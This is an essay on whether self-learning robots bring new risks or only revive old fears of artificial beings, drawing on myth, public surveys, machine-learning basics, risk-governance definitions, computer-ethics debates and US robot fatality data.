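# Self-Learning Robots and Autonomous Systems: New Risks or Old Fears of Artificial Beings?

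## The old fears and the machines that learn

A self-learning robot is a physical machine whose behaviour comes from data and practice. An ordinary industrial robot follows instructions that a programmer wrote line by line. Training a self-learning robot adjusts a large set of internal numbers until the machine's actions score well, and those numbers then determine what it does. Driverless cars are the most familiar example. The same methods produce software agents, which are programs that choose a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction.

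Scholars, engineers and lawmakers disagree about whether machines that learn bring a new kind of risk or whether people are projecting old fears onto new technology. People have imagined artificial beings that act by themselves for nearly three thousand years. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) starts with the *Iliad*, where the smith-god Hephaestus has golden handmaidens with speech and understanding, and goes on to Talos, a bronze giant of Greek epic who patrols the shore of Crete and throws boulders at invaders. Later examples include the clay golem of Jewish legend, the sorcerer's apprentice and his broom, Frankenstein's creature, and Samuel Butler's Victorian speculation that machines might evolve past people. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", the robots destroy their creators.

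Whether self-learning robots bring new risks or only familiar ones determines which safeguards to use. Engineers, insurers and courts already manage dangerous machinery by testing it, fencing it off, licensing its operators and making its manufacturer pay for defects. These tools may be enough if the risks are familiar, but they could miss any new way of causing harm that learning creates. Both overestimating and underestimating the risks can cause harm. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal warn in *Scary Robots* that exaggerated fear can keep a useful medical system out of hospitals and push governments into stifling rules, while misplaced trust has already exposed people to manipulation and loss of privacy.

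How long people have feared artificial beings does not show how dangerous self-learning robots are. People have feared fire for as long as they have used it, and it still destroys houses, while a new risk can be small.

### Four hopes and the fears attached to them

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and nonfictional works and identifies four hopes, each paired with an old fear. People hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity in the process. They hope for freedom from work but fear becoming redundant. They hope machines will satisfy their desires, including for companionship, but fear that humans will then stop needing one another. They also hope for power over others but fear that the machines that give them this power will turn on them.

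Control links the two halves of each pair. An army feels protected by intelligent weapons while it commands them, but would fear them if they stopped taking orders, even if their abilities stayed the same. In their earlier essay, Cave and Dihal traced this problem to a wish for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". A servant that can do everything its owner can needs some judgement of its own, which gives the owner reason to be nervous.

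Cave, Coughlan and Dihal tested the eight ideas on 1,078 people in the United Kingdom to see whether ordinary people think this way, and weighted the answers to represent the population. Those who had heard of AI (85%) rated each scenario from 1 to 10 on two scales, one for concern versus excitement and one for likelihood. The table gives the share who answered at the far end of each scale.

| Scenario in the survey by Cave and colleagues | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
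|---|---|---|---|
| Ease: computers do more of our daily tasks | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Obsolescence: we over-rely on machines, which replace people | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Immortality: AI medicine lets us live forever | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Inhumanity: enhanced bodies make us more machine than human | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Alienation: we prefer AI company to human company | 51% | 8% | 18% |
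| Dominance: smarter weapons strengthen our military | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Uprising: computers become more powerful than us | 45% | 7% | 30% |

Two of the scenarios presented as hopes, the perfect friend and the smarter weapon, worried more people than they pleased. Cave and colleagues take this as a sign that respondents saw the fear paired with each hope. This is plausible, but the researchers did not ask people why they answered as they did. The survey's wording also limits what it can show about fear of robot revolt, because the "uprising" scenario has computers becoming more powerful than us, and people can worry about that without expecting an attack. Cave and colleagues concede that their description of obsolescence overlapped with alienation, because it mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs.

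*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) reports the fears described in their own words by 330 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex, ethnicity and political views. They mentioned fewer jobs 144 times, irresponsible use of AI by countries or businesses 66 times and misinformation 55 times. AI becoming uncontrollable came fourth, with 49 mentions, and AI gaining consciousness had 19. Fear of losing control was therefore common, but the most common fears were about how people use AI, including employers, governments and those who spread misinformation.

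We should expect more loss of control in stories than in life, because a plot needs something to go wrong. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal makes this point about Isaac Asimov, who would have had no story if his Laws of Robotics, the rules that are supposed to keep his fictional robots safe, had worked perfectly. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, the report of four workshops with more than 150 experts, describes an analysis of over 100,000 film subtitles in which control, or the loss of it, kept recurring in films about AI. The 300 works are good evidence of what people have imagined but poor evidence of how often machines will misbehave, since novelists rarely write about machines that simply work.

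### Pots, grinding stones and discarded tools

Cave and Dihal drew their categories from English-language Western works, and Cave and colleagues caution against extending the results to the whole world, so the fear of artificial beings may be particular to the West.

Maya authors wrote down the *Popol Vuh*, which Christenson (2003) subtitles "Sacred Book of the Quiché Maya People", in the sixteenth century, after the Spanish conquest, drawing on older tradition. In it the gods make several attempts at creating people. One group, carved from wood, can talk but has no blood or sweat and accomplishes nothing for its makers, who send a flood to destroy it. Then, in the translation that Delahoyde and Hughes quote, water jars, griddles, cooking pots and grinding stones crush the wooden people's faces, while the dogs and turkeys say they will now eat those who used to eat them. In another English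 version, *The Popul Vuh*, the mill-stones complain that the screech of grinding tormented them day and night.

Japanese folklore has the tsukumogami, tools that acquire a spirit after long service, traditionally a hundred years. In the best-known tale, household tools thrown out at the year-end cleaning come to life and take revenge on people, then repent and turn to Buddhism.

Objects turn on their users in traditions that owe nothing to Frankenstein, but their motive is different. The grinding stones and the discarded tools rebel because people used them hard or threw them away, not because they are too clever or an inventor has lost control of them. If these tales carry a warning, it is about how to treat what serves you. These two traditions were chosen because they contain the motif, so they cannot show how widespread it is.

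Other evidence points to real differences between cultures. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the aggressive machines of Western stories, such as the Terminator, with those of Japanese fiction, which are more often friends or tools, like the robot cat Doraemon. Western suspicion also has historical roots. For several centuries, the skills of automaton-making survived mainly in the Byzantine and Islamic worlds. Around 850, the Banu Musa brothers, in what is now Iraq, published a book of devices that included a water-powered organ. According to the Royal Society, western Europeans therefore associated such machines with foreignness. Their unease seems to have been partly about who built the machines.

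### How a machine learns

Few of these tales reflect how today's machines get their behaviour, and recent fiction rarely does either. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), an essay on the past decade's short stories, calls the genre "curiously slow, even reluctant" to reflect machine learning. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars of AI in the summer of 2020. They heard that the dominant stories present AI as either a menace or a miracle cure and leave out the everyday reality of the technology. These were the scholars' impressions, and the study did not count stories to test them.

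A learning machine is a machine whose behaviour comes from adjusting internal numbers, called weights, to data or experience. In most current systems the weights belong to an artificial neural network, a web of simple calculations arranged in layers. Numbers that describe the situation go in at one side, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image. Each node in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up and passes the total through a simple function:

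output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant that training also adjusts, and f is a fixed function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. Each layer's outputs feed the next, and the last layer produces a usable result, such as a steering angle. A large network can have billions of weights, and no single weight represents "bicycle" or "brake".

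A robot arm that learns to pick things up shows how the weights get their values. In one common design, the arm has a camera above a bin of objects, and its network starts with random weights. The program feeds the camera's picture and several hundred possible gripper movements through the network, which estimates the probability p that each movement will produce a grasp that holds. The arm usually carries out the movement with the highest p, but sometimes it tries a different one so that the training data also cover movements that the network currently rates badly. The gripper closes and lifts, and a sensor checks whether it is holding anything. The reward r, which is the score that the machine is trained to raise, is 1 if it is and 0 if not.

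Now comes the learning. Say that p was 0.3 and the grasp held, so that the estimate was too low by 0.7. The learning algorithm changes every weight w a little:

w ← w − η · ∂(r − p)²/∂w

The fraction measures how fast the squared error would grow if that one weight went up. The algorithm moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error, by a small step whose size η the engineers choose. Afterwards the same picture and movement might score 0.32. One step changes very little, so engineers run the loop a very large number of times, often in simulation first, where a dropped mug breaks nothing, and then on real arms. Nobody writes a rule such as "take mugs by the handle", and if the arm ends up doing that, it is because gripping the handle worked during training.

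In longer tasks, such as clearing a table, the reward may come only at the end, and the algorithm has to determine which of many earlier movements contributed to it. Other systems learn from examples that people have labelled or demonstrated, rather than from rewards.

A conventional factory robot that moves car doors, by contrast, repeats a series of positions recorded by a technician. If a door arrives ten centimetres out of place, the gripper misses it. This robot can kill a person who stands in its way, but an engineer can say in advance where the arm will travel, fence off that space, and find the faulty line of the program after an accident. The learning arm copes with the misplaced door, but it has no list of positions for the engineer to check. The engineer has to rely on tests that count how many objects out of a thousand the arm picks up, including kinds it did not meet in training.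 Because the arm uses the same weights for every object, training that improves its grip on mugs may alter its grip on spoons, so the tests have to be repeated after each round of training.

It also matters when a machine stops learning. Many developers freeze the weights before release. A robot arm with frozen weights may still meet an object that it handles badly, but it will keep handling that object the same way until somebody changes the software. A machine that keeps adjusting its weights in use can behave differently in March from how it did when inspectors approved it in January. In a common intermediate arrangement, machines in the field send recordings to the company, which retrains the network centrally and sends new weights to all the machines in an update.

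As of 2026, several kinds of learning robots are in use outside the laboratory. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in some cities. Developers of robot arms and humanoid robots often start with a large network already trained on pictures and text, which lets users give instructions in ordinary words. They then train it further on recordings of people steering the robot through a task.

### The less cinematic dangers

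*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots* (2017), by the philosopher Shannon Vallor and the roboticist George Bekey, is an early work that carefully distinguishes the dangers that come from a machine's learning from those that any machine acting by itself would pose. Its main case is the driverless car. The car's network trains first in simulation, then in controlled field tests, and then perhaps "in the wild", on public roads, where loose dogs, potholes and drunk drivers lead to the most instructive mistakes.

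Their first worry is consent. A customer who switches on a car's experimental autopilot has accepted the risk, but the pedestrian in front of it becomes a test subject without agreeing to it. A utilitarian may allow this if the training saves many more lives later, while a follower of Kant would call it fundamentally immoral to use people this way. Vallor and Bekey raise the same question about a robot medic that perfects its skills on earthquake victims. They also insist that refusing to let such systems learn does harm, since human error kills many people on roads and in hospitals. Ideally, they say, developers would release a learning system only when its failure rate in controlled settings is markedly lower than the average human's.

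One can object that learner drivers also practise on public roads without pedestrians' consent. Societies accept this because learners have an instructor beside them, must earn a licence and are insured, so the risk of learning in public has at least one old precedent with working safeguards. However, the instructor is the hardest of these safeguards to apply to driverless cars. Vallor and Bekey observe that such a car may have to decide too fast for a human to supervise it.

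Vallor and Bekey tie this to a worry about odd outputs. In 2011 IBM's Watson system beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but in the same contest it answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. Cancer centres later used a version of Watson to suggest treatments. An oncologist who receives a surprising suggestion must decide whether it is brilliant or a mistake like the Toronto answer. The oncologist usually has time to look into it, but a passenger at highway speed does not. Testing reduces such outputs, but they think it virtually impossible to eliminate them all. When one injures somebody, the error may be one that no programmer introduced or could specifically have predicted, which makes it hard to say who should be held responsible.

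Vallor and Bekey list concerns that they think apply to almost any artificial agent that can act on its own: weak human oversight, opaque decisions and hidden bias, unemployment, emotional manipulation, and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust computers too much. Some of these clearly do not depend on learning, and calling them new seems wrong, however serious they are. English textile workers revolted against weaving machines in the early nineteenth century. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 civilians, after the ship's Aegis system misidentified it as a military jet. The operators had ample information to overrule the system but did not.

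Opacity and bias fit less well on the general list. Most of the chapter's own examples are products of learning, although a programmer can also write a prejudiced rule by hand. In one, researchers trained a system on Google News reports, and it completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x" with "homemaker". The system picked up the association from the texts and stored it across its weights, where someone reading the code would not find it. For opacity and bias, Vallor and Bekey therefore seem to draw the line between learning and mere autonomy in the wrong place. This matters because a programmer who finds a bad rule can delete it, but that remedy does not work on a bad set of weights.

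Vallor and Bekey mention the warnings of Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and others about machines that turn against humanity, and they favour an early discussion of long-term control. But they put "less cinematic dangers" first, because these are nearer and virtually certain to do great harm if nobody acts. The evidence in 2017 supported them, since American courts were using biased risk scores and no robots had revolted. However, a remote danger may deserve attention ahead of a near one if the loss would be large enough, and the chapter does not try to compare the two.

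They also hope that teaching the public what AI is will calm many fears. The British survey gives some reason for doubt. Of the respondents who described AI, 42% gave a plausible account of it, but Cave and colleagues point out that someone can know roughly what a thinking computer is and still hold extreme views about what it might do.

The chapter's picture of the technology is out of date. Vallor and Bekey defined AI as skill at particular, well-defined tasks, treated general intelligence as a long-term prospect at best, and described researchers as overjoyed when a robot managed a halfway convincing conversation. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, fluent conversation with a computer has become commonplace, and the same general-purpose systems write software and carry out long chains of actions as agents. The chapter also cites an Oxford estimate that 47% of American jobs were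 at significant risk, which treated creative and scientific work as fairly safe. Vallor and Bekey already doubted that judgement, and it is harder to defend now. These changes don't make the near-term dangers smaller, but they weaken one reason for putting revolt so far down the list, which was that the machines of 2017 could each do only one kind of thing.

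## What would make a class of risk new

Vallor and Bekey sorted the dangers of robots by whether they come from learning. Whether a danger is new is a separate question, since a machine that learned its behaviour can still crush a hand, as machines have for two centuries. Risk managers have had to define "new" because they must decide which hazards need fresh research and which need only inspection.

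### Definitions from risk research

OSHwiki, the online encyclopaedia of the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA), defines an emerging risk as one that is both new and increasing. A risk can be new because it was previously unknown and is caused by a new technology, process or social change. A long-standing practice can also count as a new risk if the public starts to regard it as one or scientists discover that it is harmful. For example, sitting for long unbroken periods turned out to harm even people who exercise at other times. A risk is increasing if the number of hazards behind it grows, exposure to them becomes more likely or greater, or its health effects get worse.

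Under these senses of "new", a risk can count as new because its cause is new or only because people perceive it differently. A popular film about murderous robots could therefore make robots a new risk even if the robots themselves had not changed. Counting such risks as new may suit a labour inspectorate, which has to respond to workers' worries, but it does not help determine whether a fear is justified, because the fear itself would make the risk new.

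The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), which advises governments and companies, uses a wider definition. Its *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015) describe emerging risks as "new risks or familiar risks that become apparent in new or unfamiliar conditions". Some arise because scientists know little about the effects of a new product, as with synthetic biology. Others arise when systems such as power grids become so interconnected that a small fault has surprising effects, or when the conditions around an established technology change, for example because its operators have grown overconfident. A risk is familiar when managers already have a stable and proven way of handling it. The same risk can be familiar to one manager and not to another, and it becomes more familiar as people learn to deal with it, so IRGC places emerging and familiar risks on a continuum.

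In *Emerging risk*, Flage and Aven (2015) say that an activity carries an emerging risk if background knowledge about it is weak but gives some reason to believe that a type of event new to that activity could occur. They link emerging risks to "known unknowns", things people know they do not know. They distinguish these risks from "black swans", extreme surprises that include events nobody had thought of.

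The three definitions disagree about quite simple cases. Suppose that a small plastics firm buys its first robot, a fenced arm of a kind that car plants have used for decades. Another firm is trying out the only existing example of an arm that keeps learning while it works. Applied strictly, the definitions give these verdicts:

| Case | OSHwiki | IRGC | Flage and Aven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm's first fenced robot | Not emerging: more people face the hazard, but its cause is old | Emerging for this firm, until its managers learn to handle it | Not emerging: engineers know the hazard well |
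| Single learning arm on trial, no sign of trouble | Not emerging yet: new, but not increasing | Emerging: little is known about its effects | Not emerging: nothing points to a new type of event |
| The same arm, after it makes movements that nobody can explain | Not emerging yet | Emerging | Emerging |

The definitions disagree because they serve different purposes. EU-OSHA's depends on how many people a hazard affects and how badly, IRGC's on whether a manager can cope with the risk, and Flage and Aven's on the state of the evidence. None of them requires comparing how the machine causes harm with how older machines did, though IRGC's comes closest by tying familiarity to a proven way of managing the risk.

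### The quarrel over computer ethics

Philosophers have spent decades on a similar question about computers. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), Moor argued that computers give people choices for which they have no rules, a gap he called a policy vacuum. A conceptual muddle often comes with it, because people can't write a sensible rule for something until they decide what it is. If a computer program expresses an idea, copyright traditionally protects it, and if it is a process, patents do. It might also be more like a bare idea, which nobody owns.

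Moor did not count every problem involving a computer as new. The law already covers a burglar who steals office equipment, for example, and it is incidental that the equipment includes computers. He thought computers were special because of their "logical malleability", meaning that people can shape them to perform any activity they can describe as inputs, outputs and the logical steps in between. This is why computers spread into every kind of work and why the policy vacuums spread with them.

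In *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, Johnson (2001) argued that computers raise new species of old moral issues. With a few keystrokes, one person can release a virus that damages the work of thousands of strangers. Nobody could do that before computers, but harming other people is an old kind of wrong. Johnson still rejected the "traditionalist" view that lawmakers need only extend existing rules to each new device, because somebody has to choose which existing rule fits. For example, whether email should be as private as a letter depends on whether one thinks of it as a letter or a postcard. Similarly, when lawmakers applied copyright to software, they partly decided what software was.

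In *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, Maner (1996) argues that some ethical problems are unique to computing. Such a problem must essentially involve computers and exploit some property that only computers have, and it must be one that could not have arisen without them. To test for this, he looks for a satisfactory analogy with another kind of machine, an analogy that lets us apply our moral judgement of the old case to the new one. If there is none, he considers the problem unique.

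One of Maner's cases is a hospital computer system in Washington, D.C., that collapsed on 19 September 1989. The system counted the days since the start of 1900 in a field that could hold no number above 32,767, and that day was number 32,768. A car's mileage counter also runs out of digits, but the brakes still work when it returns to zero. Maner concluded that no other machine fails the way a computer does, with one corrupted number putting everything connected to it at risk.

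This argument seems hasty. In 1986 a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, killing its crew of seven. A small part brought down a whole system there too, and the engineers had much the same duty as the hospital's programmers to find such parts beforehand. Another of Maner's examples is harder to dismiss. A simple routine that accepts a name and an address of 20 characters each and a ten-digit phone number would need about 10⁶⁶ test cases to cover every possible input. Maner also observed that programmers routinely produce software whose behaviour they do not understand. He was writing about programs written by hand, so neither incomplete testing nor puzzling behaviour began with machine learning.

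The philosopher Herman Tavani distinguishes a technology's unique features from unique ethical issues, according to a course summary by WelTec, a New Zealand polytechnic. It is a fallacy to infer that the ethical issues are unique because the features are. A number overflowing its storage space is a problem unique to computers, but it does not follow that a hospital using computers has unique obligations to its patients. It is just as unsafe to assume that an old moral principle can still be upheld by the old practical means. Those means may need replacing, as copyright lawyers found when copying a work became free and the copies became perfect.

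Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, called the belief that computer ethics has absolutely unique issues "radical" and the belief that it has new species of old issues "conservative". Similar positions have reappeared in the ethics of AI. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, leans towards the radical side and argues that AI needs new normative theory because the traditional concepts are inadequate. One of her examples is a rescue robot that must either save the larger group or give every person an equal chance. Ships' captains and doctors faced this dilemma before there were robots. With a robot, however, somebody has to decide in advance and in general terms, whereas a captain could decide on the spot.

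Novelty may also be the wrong place to start. *The Failure of the Uniqueness Approach*, a critique of the ethics of nanotechnology, objects to commentators who begin by looking for concerns that no other technology raises, because they may pass over serious problems merely because those problems are shared. Yet whether people consider a problem new affects how they respond to it. If an ethical question is an old one in a new setting, people can argue from earlier cases, as *The Distinctiveness of AI Ethics, and Implications for Ethical Codes* points out, but they will approach it very differently if they believe it is unique. Misjudging whether a danger is new therefore leads people either to ignore useful experience or to rely on experience that does not apply.

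### Four tests

Four tests can separate the different things people mean when they call a risk new. They combine the ideas above but are not an established standard, and no author discussed so far proposes them as a set.

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the harm of a kind that nothing earlier could cause? |
| Pathway | Does the harm come about by a causal route that no earlier technology had? |
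| Safeguard | Do the safeguards that work for known classes of risk fail here? |
| Scale | Is the risk only larger, faster or more frequent than a known one? |

The outcome test is the least useful, because many things before learning machines could also kill, injure, deceive or impoverish people. Johnson's point about old moral categories applies here, since we could hardly recognise something as a harm if it had nothing in common with the harms we know.

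The result of the pathway test depends on how much detail the description of the pathway includes. "A machine struck a worker" describes a very old kind of event, while "a gripper struck a worker after the fourteenth software update" describes one that has probably never happened before. A sensible description includes only the details that affect whether a safeguard works. The robot's colour can be left out, because a padlock on the power switch works equally well on a robot of any colour. If training has changed how the arm moves since its last inspection, that change should be included, because the inspection may no longer protect anybody. On this view, a class of risk is a group of risks that share a causal pathway and therefore call for the same safeguards.

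The safeguard test distinguishes a safeguard that fails from one that nobody used. IRGC similarly traces uncertainty either to missing knowledge about causes or to a failure to apply existing knowledge. If a worker dies because the employer never installed a fence, the death is not evidence that fences no longer work. Known safeguards fail the test only when people apply them properly and the harm still occurs, or when people cannot apply them without giving up the machine's purpose.

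An increase in scale alone usually calls for more of the same safeguards. If a factory doubles its robots, it needs twice as many fences and perhaps a second inspector. But some safeguards have a limit beyond which adding more of them does not help. A car at 110 kilometres an hour travels about 30 metres every second. A supervisor who needs two seconds to notice a mistake and take the wheel will do so about 60 metres too late, and adding a second supervisor would not shorten that distance.

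Smallness can defeat a safeguard as well as speed. Maner describes a bank programmer who takes half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts and collects $6,000 a year. Banks rely partly on customers to notice missing money. If customers ignore any loss below some threshold T, a thief who takes an amount s from each of n accounts, with s smaller than T, collects

total = n × s

and can raise the total by raising n, without any single customer ever having a reason to complain. Theft is as old as property. What changed is that a computer made each tiny theft almost free, so that a thief could profit from amounts too small for the old safeguard to catch.

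The safeguard test therefore determines whether a class of risk is new in the sense that matters for policy, and the pathway and scale tests help explain why the safeguards fail. If a fence still blocks a novel pathway, lawmakers have little to do, even if engineers have reason to study it. A new risk also moves towards the familiar end of IRGC's continuum once engineers find a safeguard that works and inspectors know how to check it.

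None of the tests measures how large a risk is. Falls from ladders would fail all four and still kill people every year.

### Deaths by industrial robot

Conventional industrial robots are a good first case because they match the popular image of the killer robot and there are figures on them. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023), a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched a national census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "laser guided". Layne then read each description to check that a robot had been involved, and found 41 such deaths in 26 years.

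In 34 of these cases (83%) the robot was a stationary one, and in 32 (78%) the robot struck the victim while moving under its own power. At least 24 of the victims (58.5%) died during maintenance. Where the description gave the type of maintenance, it was mostly clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. According to investigators' reports, one worker was on top of a robot looking for mislaid tools when the moulding machine started its next cycle, and another was pulling debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed him.

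Industrial robots add nothing new on the outcome test, since people had died in machinery long before the first one. The pathway is nearly as old. A powerful machine stops, somebody reaches in, and the machine starts again because a sensor trips or its cycle resumes. Presses and moulding machines can kill in the same way. A robot arm sweeps through a larger space than most machines, which can create hazards that are easy to overlook. The US public health agency CDC (1985) reported an early death in which neither the operator nor the other workers seemed to have recognised that the back of the robot could pin someone against a fixed pole. But being crushed in a closing gap is a standard machinery hazard, and engineers can find such gaps by tracing the arm's path.

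The safeguards are equally familiar. Workers stay outside a fence while the robot runs, and before anyone goes in they cut the power and lock the switch so nobody can turn it back on. Layne considers full shutdown and respect for the fenced area the most effective way to prevent deaths from traditional robots. In the investigated cases that Layne describes, the robot still had power or nobody had locked it out. The barrier in the 1985 report was probably weaker against someone who meant to enter than against someone who wandered in, but that flaw was specific to its design. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, a later study of severe but mostly non-fatal accidents, again points to guards, along with sensors that can detect a single hand or arm.

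This pattern did not change as more robots were installed. Robot-related deaths stayed between seven and nine in each of the five-year or six-year periods that Layne compares, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. Because the deaths are American and the installations are global, the two figures cannot give a death rate or show whether each robot became safer.

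Robots accounted for a very small share of machine-related deaths. According to LexisNexis (2015), a study of the same census found about 770 machine-related deaths a year between 1992 and 2010, while Layne counted fewer than two robot-related deaths a year. These figures do not show that a robot is safer than a tractor or a saw, because there are far fewer robots and fewer people work near them.

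Layne's total may be too low, as he acknowledges, because there is no agreed definition of a robot and the search missed any death whose description did not contain its search terms. An earlier NIOSH count from the same census, reported in ISHN's *OSHA in the age of robotics*, found more deaths in fewer years: 61 between 1992 and 2015. The reason for the difference is unclear. Even the higher count comes to only two or three deaths a year, and whether the risk is new depends on how the people died rather than on the exact number.

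Conventional industrial robots therefore belong to a known class of risk, although the stories treat them as different. The figures provide very little evidence about machines that learn, because they end in 2017 and most of the robots they cover seem to have been conventional.

Some changes in robot risk come from causes other than learning. Layne expects new difficulties from collaborative robots, or cobots, which work beside people without a fence. The fence fails the safeguard test here because it would defeat the machine's purpose. But a cobot can follow a program that somebody wrote line by line. Sharing a workspace rules out the fence, so engineers have to replace it with another safeguard, such as limits on how hard the arm can push, whether or not the arm has learned anything.

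### Whether past false alarms count against a fear

Someone may accept all this and still dismiss the fear because it is old. People have panicked about new technologies many times, and the world has survived. In 2020 the psychologist Amy Orben described a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", named after the figure in Greek myth who must roll a boulder uphill forever. When a new technology such as the radio or the smartphone spreads, parents worry about what it does to children, and politicians turn to scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology, and public attention moves to a newer one before they can reach a firm conclusion.

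The strongest form of the argument from false alarms is about track records. People who raised earlier alarms were often intelligent and sincere, and had reasons to think their case was different. If most of them were wrong, feeling sure that this time is different is poor evidence that it is. Anyone who now fears learning robots should explain what they know that the earlier worriers did not.

The roboticist Alan Winfield was similarly sceptical in Robohub's *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017). He called an out-of-control superintelligence a fantasy and said that robots need "good old fashioned (and rather dull) safety engineering", for the same reasons that washing machines, cars and aeroplanes do. His position is close to the view of AI as a normal technology, but he still wanted a regulator for driverless cars modelled on the one for aviation, with its own accident investigators.

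The track-record argument deserves some weight, but it is easy to misjudge how much. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this clearer:

odds of danger after an alarm = odds before × P(alarm if dangerous) / P(alarm if safe)

If people raise the alarm about every new technology, the probability of alarm is 1 whether the technology is dangerous or safe. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, so the alarm does not change the odds of danger. Similarly, when a smoke detector goes off every morning, its alarm is not evidence that the house is on fire or that it is safe. So even if fear of artificial beings is completely automatic, it follows at most that we should ignore the fear and examine the machine.

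Where a belief comes from does not settle whether it is true. In *Artificial Stupidity*, Falk (2020) traces what he calls "Frankenstein Syndrome", the fear that AI will become superhuman and escape control, to Mary Shelley's 1818 novel. Other critics read robot stories as a disguised fear of slave revolt. Either account may explain well why the fear is popular, but neither shows that it is unfounded. Falk himself grants that superintelligence may be possible.

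The track record also depends on which alarms one counts. Orben's examples concern the effects of media on young people's minds. Industrial materials have a much worse record. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers, but the United Kingdom did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and other scientists reported a hole in it eleven years later. It is not obvious whether a robot that learns is more like a radio serial or an industrial chemical, and we cannot find out by studying old panics.

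Some alarms look false because people acted on them. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict the gases that destroy ozone, and someone who knows only that the worst never happened could mistake the warning for hysteria. In Orben's cycle, a fear can also fade without anyone having shown that it was wrong, if researchers move on to the next technology before they finish studying the last one.

A record of past alarms also cannot include one about total destruction that came true, because nobody would be left to record it. If humanity had faced ten such dangers, each with a 10% chance of ending everything, its chance of surviving all ten would have been 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The survivors would look back on ten false alarms out of ten, just as they would if there had never been any danger. Philosophers disagree about how far our own survival should count as evidence that the risks were low, but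 a perfect record is less reassuring than it looks. This argument applies only to the most extreme fears. If robots had been killing factory workers in large numbers, there would have been plenty of witnesses, so Layne's figures are evidence against that fear.

Winfield's comparison with washing machines has a different weakness. Ordinary safety engineering works when engineers can trace how a machine might do harm, and it is disputed whether they can do this with a learning machine. Winfield seems to have partly recognized the problem, since he was leading work on a standard under which it should always be possible to find out why a robot made a particular decision. A washing machine can easily meet that requirement, but how to meet it with a large neural network is a research problem.

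### Whether the old fear crowds out the real dangers

A more modest objection, which Falk makes, is that worrying about superhuman machines distracts the public from stupid ones already in use. His example is GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network from 2014 that correctly identified about 93% of 150,000 pictures that were new to it. It sorted everything into 1,000 categories and could not recognise that a picture belonged to none of them, so it could give an absurd answer with great confidence. Such a program will never rebel, but Falk points out that related networks identify people in airports. Spiegel likewise thinks that people overestimate the danger of extinction and badly underestimate the loss of privacy and the spread of faked video.

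Press coverage helps explain the suspicion. In 2009 a journalist asked Winfield whether he was surprised that an association of AI researchers was going to discuss robot ethics. He was not, and both agreed that it was a rather dull story, but that Sunday the newspaper ran it under the headline "Scientists fear revolt of killer robots".

But frightening headlines may not make people worry less about other risks. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 with three survey experiments on 10,800 people. They showed participants headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry. This fits the American survey in which people mentioned lost jobs about three times as often as uncontrollable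 AI.

The result is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at the wrong machine. It is weaker evidence about newspapers, research funders and parliaments, which have limited space, money and time even if public concern can grow. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, whereas Falk's complaint is about two centuries of novels and films, and no survey can compare today's public with one that never encountered those stories.

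## Behaviour that nobody wrote

In Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, Victor Frankenstein selects the parts of his creature's body but has no say in what it learns, because he flees on the night it comes to life. The creature hides in a hovel beside a cottage and watches the poor family inside through a crack in the wall. It picks up their speech, learns to read, comes to share their joys and sorrows, and secretly gathers firewood for them. When it finally shows itself, the son beats it with a stick and the family moves away. Later it saves a girl from drowning, and a man shoots it. It kills Victor's young brother only after all this, and it later tells Victor that "misery made me a fiend."

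The golem and the apprentice's broom cause trouble by carrying out orders, but nobody ordered Frankenstein's creature to kill. It learned violence from the way people treated it, so Victor could not have found the cause in his laboratory notes. The novel is an early story about an artificial being made dangerous by what it learned. Its details are a poor guide to self-learning robots, because the creature has human feelings and explains its motives at length.

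### Wiener, Samuel and a game of checkers

In 1960, it became a matter of public dispute whether a machine can do anything its maker did not put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that it cannot. People who held this belief inferred that a machine's makers could always step in and change its course, and they dismissed Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of humanity. Wiener granted that the machines of Butler's time were far less hazardous, because they "involved only power". But the machines of 1960 also did some thinking and communicating, so assumptions that had held for steam engines no longer applied.

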